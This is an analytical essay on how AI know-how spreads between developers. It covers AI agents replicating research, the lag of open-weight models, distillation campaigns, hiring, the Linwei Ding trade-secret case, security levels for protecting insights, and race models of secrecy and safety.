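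The papers were poor, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents began with hypotheses that resembled the authors' first ideas, then dropped them after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. An AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

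The AI reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but listed them among numerous minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. This bears directly on taste, because the agents had written down the right criticisms but could not tell which ones were fatal to the paper. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this a failure of creativity, judgement or something else.

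The team repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and got similar results, though that agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. The sample is tiny. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose. The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest available model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited it on AI research. These reservations cast more doubt on the low grades than on the finding about engineering, which went against what the team expected.

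A thief, however, starts with the leader's answer to the open question and needs only someone to make it work on different hardware. Agents do much better on tests of reproduction, which are closer to that task. In CORE-Bench, agents must reproduce published computational studies from the authors' code and data. When it came out in 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. By December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 solved 78%, or 95% after the benchmark's creators corrected faulty marking by hand. Agents also do well where they can measure every small gain. Kirgis and colleagues note that the company Prime Intellect reports agents beating its human baseline in the NanoGPT speedrun.

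None of these tests involves thousands of chips running for weeks, where one wrong decision about a restart can waste more than the whole budget of the Kirgis experiment. The nearest public evidence is OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not mention this in the smaller model's 81-page technical document. An AI agent inside OpenAI can also draw on the company's code, records and staff, while a thief would have at most some of the code and records.

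## How fast do rivals catch up, and through which channels?

Rivals trail the leading AI developers by months, according to public measurements. We would expect a lag of years if unwritten skill were a high barrier. Most of these measurements compare closed models, which customers can use but not download, with open-weight models. Chinese companies now make most of the best open-weight models, so the comparison is also rough evidence of how far behind America's main foreign rivals are.

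### Four months, or seven

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models lagged the world's best model by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, they took the open-weight model with the highest score on Epoch's capability index and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than it. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as level if it comes out ahead in 5% of the repeated calculations that measure uncertainty. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months.

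The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Since the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. The same data therefore support a lag of four to seven months. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for 2023 to 2025.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through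 most of 2025.

A lag of this kind measures how long ago the leaders had the capabilities followers have now, and followers may take longer to reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4 on a widely used index of benchmarks, but both scored 51 points when the best closed model was already at 60. AISI likewise warns that its result does not predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. In a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

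Public benchmarks also tend to make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because followers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from errors by the outside companies that host open models for private testing, since a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is.

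### How GPT-3 spread

Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traces how other developers acquired models like GPT-3. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, though outsiders did not learn of it for another year. The first successful replication of GPT-3 itself was Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3 was published. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, had also tried but failed.

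DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips. Cottier thinks they lacked only the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and would improve so predictably with scale. For most other developers, the main obstacle was compute, followed by a shortage of experienced people. Few had trouble getting data, since the raw text for GPT-3 cost only about $660,000 to collect. Most of the ideas had already been published, so few developers lacked those either.

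Followers also paid much less than OpenAI had:

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Newer chips, up to six times as efficient, account for part of the saving. Published methods and free software for large training runs also made the work easier.

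Money could make up for some missing know-how. Cottier estimated that with about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven laboratories had the skill and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could do it, because they could afford more failed runs.

He also estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have made one of the same discoveries about six months later (90% confidence interval 1 to 18 months). These are one researcher's judgements, but if they are about right, total secrecy would have given OpenAI an extra half a year on the central idea, while the cost of compute held most followers back for longer.

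By the time of GPT-4, catching up had become more expensive. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 405B, arrived more than a year later. The next large idea after GPT-4 spread to rivals much faster.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, four months later, in January 2025. That is a short time to copy a new kind of model, but DeepSeek had earlier work to build on.

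When OpenAI announced o1, it disclosed the general approach, which was to use reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length. It published graphs showing that scores on a mathematics competition rose with more training and with more time to think, along with a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. It did not disclose the specific training method, the data or the size of the model, and customers could see only summaries of the reasoning they paid for.

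DeepSeek was working on similar problems before o1 came out. In February 2024, seven months earlier, it published a reinforcement learning method called GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each problem and scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Using the average for comparison removes the need for a second large network to judge how promising each answer is, which saves memory and compute.

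According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, its researchers applied GRPO directly to their base model, DeepSeek-V3, without first showing it any worked solutions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. The model's score on the American mathematics competition AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew longer without anyone telling it to write more. These answers mixed languages and were hard to read, so to make the final R1, the researchers started again with a few thousand readable examples and added further stages of training. They also reported two failed approaches, including rewarding each reasoning step separately. OpenAI's announcement gave none of these details.

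Distillation from OpenAI may still have helped. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). Any help most likely came through V3. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek added that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included them deliberately. Those answers may have helped make V3 capable enough for reinforcement learning to work. It is harder to see how DeepSeek could have copied o1's reasoning on a large scale, because OpenAI hid it. Other groups soon reproduced the effect with small open models and simple puzzles, which is good evidence that the method works without o1's outputs.

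The cost of R1 depends on what one counts. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for V3's final training run, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. These figures are plausible for the training runs alone, given that Epoch AI estimates V3's training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's, and V3 came 21 months later. But DeepSeek's figures exclude salaries, earlier research and failed experiments. In Cottier's two cases, total compute cost about four times as much as the final run, which would suggest $20–25 million for V3 and R1 together. Owning the hardware costs far more. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei cites an unconfirmed report that the company had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he values at about $1 billion.

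So DeepSeek already had a good base model, a suitable algorithm and a lot of chips. It still needed to know that reasoning training was worth a large investment, and o1 showed that. The four months between the two releases are how long a well-prepared follower took to finish, and a less prepared one would have needed longer.

### Publications, weights and products

Rivals can learn ideas from published papers, and engineering know-how from the best of them. DeepSeek described V3's design and training in a long technical report. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a larger model that closely follows V3's design, as Moonshot states in its own report. This let Moonshot focus on other work, such as adapting the Muon optimizer to a very large training run. Chinese followers learn from one another as well as from the American leaders.

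Released weights give others a working model but don't reveal how it was trained. Cottier estimates that Meta's release of OPT-175B let hundreds to thousands of researchers get a model of GPT-3's size on request. Until then, only organisations that had trained such a model themselves had the weights. Others can also train released models further. DeepSeek turned six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta into reasoning models by training them on about 800,000 examples that it had produced mostly with R1.

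Rivals learn mainly from a product on sale that something works. Cottier found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up its imitators more than anything else, including donated compute and free software. Several developers responded to o1 within months. Alibaba released a small reasoning model in November 2024, and Google released one in December. Moonshot announced its own within days of R1.

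### Distillation through paid access

A rival that distils a model through paid access gains part of its capability from the answers it collects. It also gains some of the leader's data work indirectly, because a model trained on expensive expert examples will produce similar ones on request.

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The requests concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that when Anthropic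 released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI had made similar charges in a memo to Congress that month, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories.

More accusations have followed. In June Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had run the largest campaign yet against Claude. American security agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September, and Anthropic's own count has reached seven laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

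The Chinese government has answered more fully than the companies. Its commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including in the United States, use distillation to learn from one another's models (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims by late February, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. Anthropic objects to fraudulent accounts and to competitors using Claude's outputs in breach of its terms.

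None of these disclosures shows how much the accused companies' models improved. In DeepSeek's own experiments, 800,000 examples were enough to turn ordinary small models into good reasoners. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude are about 16 times that number, enough to matter a great deal if MiniMax trained on most of them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000. They could still have been useful, because in some of them DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, and a developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. But 150,000 exchanges are unlikely to explain most of what DeepSeek's models can do. Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects on its own service, so the true totals may be higher.

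Anthropic also has an interest, as a competitor and as a supporter of export controls on chips. It argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthen the case for controls. This is partly right, because the follower still has to train a large model before the copied answers are of much use. But the copying itself requires little more than money and accounts.

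### Hiring

People who change jobs bring the ideas they remember and judgement that nobody has written down. The clearest example is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Several of them had worked on GPT-3 or on the scaling laws behind it, and within a year the company had trained a 52-billion-parameter language model. Cottier found that experienced people were the scarcest input after compute, which helps explain how Anthropic moved so quickly.

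After its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, Meta tried the same approach with more money, recruiting researchers from OpenAI and other rivals that summer for a new laboratory. The laboratory's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had helped to create ChatGPT. Its first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released the month before. Hiring probably contributed to the recovery, but Meta had also spent heavily on chips and paid about $14 billion for almost half of Scale AI, a training-data company, so nobody can say how much.

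### Theft, and the case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from an AI developer involved engineering know-how. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. Prosecutors said the files described Google's AI chips, the network cards that link its machines, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. The charges do not show that he took model weights. In 2023, while still at Google, he founded a company in Shanghai called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

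In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the prosecution had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria upheld the trade secret convictions, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison.

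The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI progress had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

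The prosecution established that more than 2,000 pages left Google, but there is little sign that anyone gained much from them. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training models, though no leading model is known to have come from it. Ding's lawyer told the jury that for months his client had "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The lawyer had an interest in saying so, but designs for chips and data centres are of limited use to a start-up that cannot manufacture the chips. A large company or a state could have made more use of them. More capable thieves are also less likely to end up in court, so we can learn little from this one case about how much theft helps rivals catch up.

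### Does catching up show that data drives progress?

In a June 2026 essay, now titled *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel infers from how quickly rivals catch up that data is the main driver of AI progress. He starts from Epoch AI's figure of four months for the lag. Followers can copy data by distilling it from a publicly sold model, he reasons, but they cannot copy settings, training tricks or small changes to a network's design this way. If these were behind most progress, followers would find it harder to catch up than they do.

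DeepSeek's experiments support the first step. Its researchers took one open model with 32 billion parameters and tried two ways of teaching it to reason. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought it to 47% on AIME. Training on R1's outputs brought it to 73%, with much less compute. A leader's outputs can evidently pass on in days what the follower could not have produced with its own resources. (The small model saw R1's full reasoning, which the American companies mostly hide.)

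The argument wrongly assumes that tricks don't spread if nobody can distil them. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish theirs in detail, employees take them to new jobs, and the weights of an open model reveal its design. If tricks mattered a great deal and spread quickly, we should expect a short lag. Patel's experiment with Han, which found larger gains from new data than from new recipes, is better evidence for his conclusion than the lag is.

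GPT-4 also fits Patel's argument poorly. Rivals could buy access to its outputs from early 2023, yet open-weight developers took more than a year to match it, and Meta did so with a training run that was probably larger than OpenAI's. Access to a leader's outputs was not enough while followers lacked compute. Patel could reply that developers have since learned to distil better, and that reasoning and coding are easier to copy than general knowledge.

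Independent discovery also explains some of the catching up. DeepSeek had GRPO before o1 appeared, and OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla result when DeepMind published it. Researchers who read the same papers and face the same obstacles often try the same things.

Compute estimates suggest that followers still have some special advantage beyond the field's general progress. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150.0 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates K2.5's training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and GPT-5's at 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as much, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If methods and data improve 3× a year across the field, six months of progress would explain a factor of about 1.7. At 10× a year, it would explain a factor of about 3. This leaves a factor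 of roughly 4 to 7. Distillation could explain the rest, since Moonshot's total leaves out the compute used to build any model it copied from. Tuning to public benchmarks could also explain some of it.

Comparing lags between tasks would be a better test. If followers catch up mainly through distillation, they should be furthest behind where leaders withhold their best models or train them to refuse, because that leaves little to copy. Kimi K3's poor performance at hacking fits this prediction, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. But according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models also trail by about seven months at judging photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, an ability no company withholds from its customers.

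Scale could still matter a great deal even if Patel is right about data. He describes reinforcement learning as a way of producing data, in which a developer uses a great deal of compute to find correct solutions and then trains the model to predict them. A follower who distils that data benefits indirectly from the leader's compute.

### What a short lag can show

At the growth rate used earlier, 15× a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.5-fold gap in effective compute, and a seven-month lag to a fivefold gap. So the leaders' combined advantage in compute, methods and data is fairly small, as far as it shows up in released models. That advantage cannot include many valuable secrets that the best followers don't already know.

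We cannot infer from the lag how much of the advantage comes from compute and how much from methods, so we cannot use it to estimate what stealing the methods would be worth.

A short lag also does not show that espionage is unimportant, because the measured lag already includes the effect of any past theft. If Chinese developers are four months behind with stolen information but would be eight months behind without it, theft has halved their lag. An observer who saw only the four-month lag might conclude that there was little left to steal.

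Release dates can make the gap between a leader and its followers look smaller or larger than it is. DeepMind had Gopher for a year before describing it, and a leader that holds back its best model today makes followers look closer than they are. A follower can also hold back, but one that gives its models away to win users has less reason to wait.

The steadiness of the lag is more informative than its length. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months for 2023 to 2025 and four months for early 2026, a period in which the frontier advanced a long way. To stay that close, followers must have kept improving about as fast as the leaders. The benefit of any single theft would have faded over that time, but followers could have sustained the pace through their own research, new publications, repeated distillation, regular movement of staff, or spies with continuing access.

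## When is secrecy worth its costs?

A developer can guard its code and documents, but it cannot take back a published paper or stop competitors from testing a product it sells. Guarding code and documents slows the developer's own work, because the people who invent a method and the people who apply it have to talk to one another about it. Secrecy is therefore worthwhile only if it delays rivals more than it delays the developer.

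### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for insights, adapted from RAND's framework for model weights. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it and should stop attackers with more people, time and money.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | What the organisation adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Multi-factor login, encryption, software that detects intrusions |
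| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, security training, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an employee | Formal compartments with lists of who may enter, screening of new staff, monitoring of unusual activity, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | A state agency with 100 specialists, a year and $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, approval of travel and publications, remote work only from approved sites |
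| 5 | A leading state with 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion | Government-standard secure buildings, security-cleared staff, no remote work, perhaps living quarters on site |

Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice. Many AI developers probably follow them already, and the rest could do so without much disruption to their work. Staff start to notice the restrictions at level 3, although defence contractors and other regulated firms work under similar ones.

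Levels 4 and 5 change how an organisation works. A company can keep weights on a few servers and off laptops, but researchers carry insights in their heads and can give one away in conversation without meaning to. To protect an insight from a determined state, the company has to control where its researchers talk, where they travel and what they publish. Those with the most sensitive access must also report relationships that could expose them to pressure. The company may need a government's help with some of this, particularly security clearances, and secure buildings can take years to finish. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that an organisation at level 5 could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

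These levels are based on expert judgement. Ten experts attended a two-day workshop in May 2025, and another ten contributed without attending. They rated how feasible each kind of attack was and how well each defence would work, and the RAND team used the gaps between the ratings to adjust levels that looked too weak or too strong. The team did not test the levels against real attacks or measure how much they slow research. Most of the twenty experts were security specialists, who were better placed to judge how well the defences would work than how much they would slow research.

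The experts agreed about the lower security levels but not the upper ones. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence thought them essential against states. Those who wanted strict security and those who stressed its expense agreed that the measures most disruptive to research were expensive and were needed to stop a capable state. They disagreed about whether protecting the insights justified the expense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that decision to each company.

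### What secrecy costs

Suppose compartments slow a company's progress on methods by a fifth. At the growth rates used earlier to convert a lead into months, the company loses about one month of lead every year. In the earlier examples, stealing all of a leader's methods saved a rival 5 months when compute supplied most of the lead and 10 months when methods did. The compartments are therefore worthwhile only if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 20 percentage points in the first case or 10 in the second. The cut would have to be larger if the rival was about to find the same methods anyway.

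Nobody has measured the slowdown, so the figure of a fifth is only an illustration. The slowdown would probably be larger at level 5, where people in the most sensitive compartments are not allowed to work in any other. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out as a particular difficulty.

Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that the scientists who lead AI development strongly prefer to share knowledge. At level 4 the company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that touch on sensitive work. At level 5 only people cleared by one country can access the most sensitive insights, which excludes much of the world's talent.

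Vetting turns away loyal people as well as spies. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, fewer than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees were Soviet spies. At a company with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, a screening process that catches nine spies but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag about 500 loyal employees. A company that rejects everyone it flags loses talent to competitors that vet less, including those that care less about safety. The loss can also help a foreign rival. The United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missile systems for China.

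The public benefits from outside scrutiny, which secrecy reduces. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing to build very capable AI promotes secrecy and hinders public debate about the risks. The espionage study offers a possible precedent from the early Cold War, when the United States built a large thermonuclear arsenal without seriously studying the catastrophic risks of using it. Secrecy could similarly make it harder for safety researchers to notice that an AI system has goals its makers did not intend. Secrecy may also outlast the reason for it, and the historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the study, warns that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast".

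A company can reduce this drawback by hiding how it trains a model while publishing what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Outsiders still couldn't check the training itself, so protecting whistle-blowers, one of RAND's level 2 measures, becomes more important.

Finally, rivals who can't see each other's progress may misjudge it. Uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the American atomic bomb programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1947 *Newsweek* article in which Albert Einstein said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

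### Does a large lead make a race safer?

One argument against espionage applies whichever side one wants to win. A developer far ahead of its rivals has time to work on safety, but one with a rival close behind may cut corners to stay in front. If so, spying that narrows the lead increases the danger for everyone.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

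score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the second-place team must choose a level of safety more than Δ below the leader's. It will do this whenever the leader's safety is above Δ/e, so the leader lowers its own safety to Δ/e, or stays at 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. If e is 1, a lead of 0.8 means a 20% chance of disaster. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.3, the chance rises to 70%.

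The model's more surprising result concerns information. These are the chances of disaster that its formulas give for two teams:

| µ and e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in the first column in all three rows, but secrecy can't produce that column's ignorance, where teams don't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to that state, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers today have scaling laws and benchmarks to guide them. Secrecy between companies can only move a race from the last column to the middle one. That lowers the risk in the first two rows but raises it in the third, where teams are moderately hostile and a low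 µ means that cutting corners matters more relative to capability.

### Changing the assumptions

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating one rival is

P = exp(m × k) / (exp(m × k) + exp(m × k of rival))

where m is how decisive the race is. A team ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 99% of the time when m is 10. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut corners. Unless the race is very decisive, the calming effect is stronger, so public information is safer than private information. The conclusion that knowing about rivals raises the danger therefore depends on leaving luck out.

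How decisive a race is depends partly on what drives progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology refines an existing one. If they are right, seeing a rival's position is dangerous mainly when scale decides the race. That is also when a position is hardest to hide, because large data centres are easy to see. If progress depends on new ideas, hiding capabilities would usually make the race more dangerous.

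The claim that a larger lead is safer also has exceptions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile, will not deploy early unless it catches up, so a theft that helps it catch up adds risk. But a capable and very hostile laggard will deploy early while it is behind, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up.

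*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the worry about laggards. In a simplified race, people who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and people also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. This evidence is only suggestive, because playing a game is very different from running an AI company, but it does show why a leader's caution may not be enough to make a race safe.

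The race argument also assumes that the leader knows it is ahead. A reader of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* objected that without spying or open information, a cautious developer would have to assume its rivals were at least level with it and would spend as little as possible on safety. Secrecy can therefore preserve a lead while removing the confidence that was supposed to make the leader careful. These models also assume that developers know how dangerous their work is, but a real leader that underestimates the danger may use its lead to build faster.

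The most robust part of the argument concerns enmity. Discovered spying tends to increase enmity, and greater enmity never lowers the risk in either Armstrong and colleagues' model or Stafford and colleagues'. The exposure of Alan Nunn May's atomic spying in 1946 may have reduced the chance of putting nuclear weapons under international control. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that this effect probably outweighs the cases in which a narrower gap makes a race safer. That seems reasonable when spies steal methods, because the theft strengthens the thief as well as angering the victim. It is less clear when spies only learn about a rival's progress, since such spying could have corrected the American fear of a German bomb.

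So the race argument gives a fairly good reason to oppose the theft of methods, and a weaker one for hiding capabilities.

### What to protect under each view of progress

If compute decides who leads, most of the protection comes from security for weights and from chip controls, which only a government can impose. A rival short of compute would stay well behind even if it stole every method, but stealing the weights would give it the leader's current model at once. A company might then protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, which would let its researchers keep talking freely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this combination reasonable if the weights are at greater risk.

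Compartments and staff vetting matter more if progress depends mainly on short ideas. Suppose a company's methods make it 10 times as efficient as a rival, and the company splits them among four compartments that each contribute an equal factor of about 1.8. A leak from one compartment then makes the rival 1.8 times as efficient, which advances it by about 2.5 months instead of the 10 it would gain from all four. But a company can't divide an advantage that consists of one idea, and everyone who applies the idea has to know it.

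Such secrets also tend not to last. Cottier estimates that complete secrecy would have protected GPT-3's central idea for only about six more months. The strictest protections take years to set up, so a company would have to start before it had the idea. It would recover the cost only if it kept having ideas that rivals could not quickly match.

If AI progress depends mainly on know-how, keeping experienced people matters most. Competitors can hire them openly, so a company has to offer good pay, plenty of compute and work worth staying for. Losing a group, as OpenAI did when Anthropic's founders left, is a bigger danger than a single resignation. Strict security can give researchers more reasons to leave by barring them from travelling, publishing or working from home.

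Some of these measures strengthen one another. Chip controls make stolen methods that depend on scale less useful, and secrecy about methods that need few chips keeps those methods from undermining the controls. Securing model weights protects the methods an expert could infer from them, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as a foundation for protecting insights. Keeping staff satisfied also improves security, since disgruntled employees are among the threats that level 3 should stop.

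A company that doesn't know whether scale or insights drive progress has good reason to adopt the first three levels, along with stronger security for its weights. These levels guard against criminals and careless or disloyal staff, whatever the source of the company's lead, and let it keep a familiar corporate structure. They would not reliably stop a capable foreign intelligence service. Going further makes sense for insights that would give a rival a large advantage and that the rival is unlikely to find soon on its own.

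### The case for openness

Today's leading AI labs also owe much of their progress to other people's publications. OpenAI built GPT-3 on the Transformer, which Google had published. Publishing it helped a competitor, but it also sped up the field and let outside researchers examine and improve the design.

Sharing can also make rivals less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or merging into joint projects to reduce enmity, and warn that secrecy can hinder trust. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself because both sides benefit from keeping it. A leader that hides everything has less to offer in such a bargain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely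 to race too, so a company or government that treats its lead as a weapon may help cause a race.

Publication is hard to reverse, though, and one developer can make the decision for everybody. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* takes this point from Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, who call the problem the unilateralist's curse. If five groups independently hold the same dangerous finding, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one will publish it is 67%. Groups therefore have reason to consult one another before publishing, and to hold back when most of them think they should.

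Wellerstein suggests that secrecy may be justified when others are unlikely to discover the information independently, when its possible harms are large compared with its benefits, and when controls can contain it. Most general improvements in AI training fail at least one of these conditions. A better optimizer, for example, has many good uses, and someone else will probably find a similar one soon. The case for secrecy is stronger for a technique that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to develop, if few people are close to finding it.
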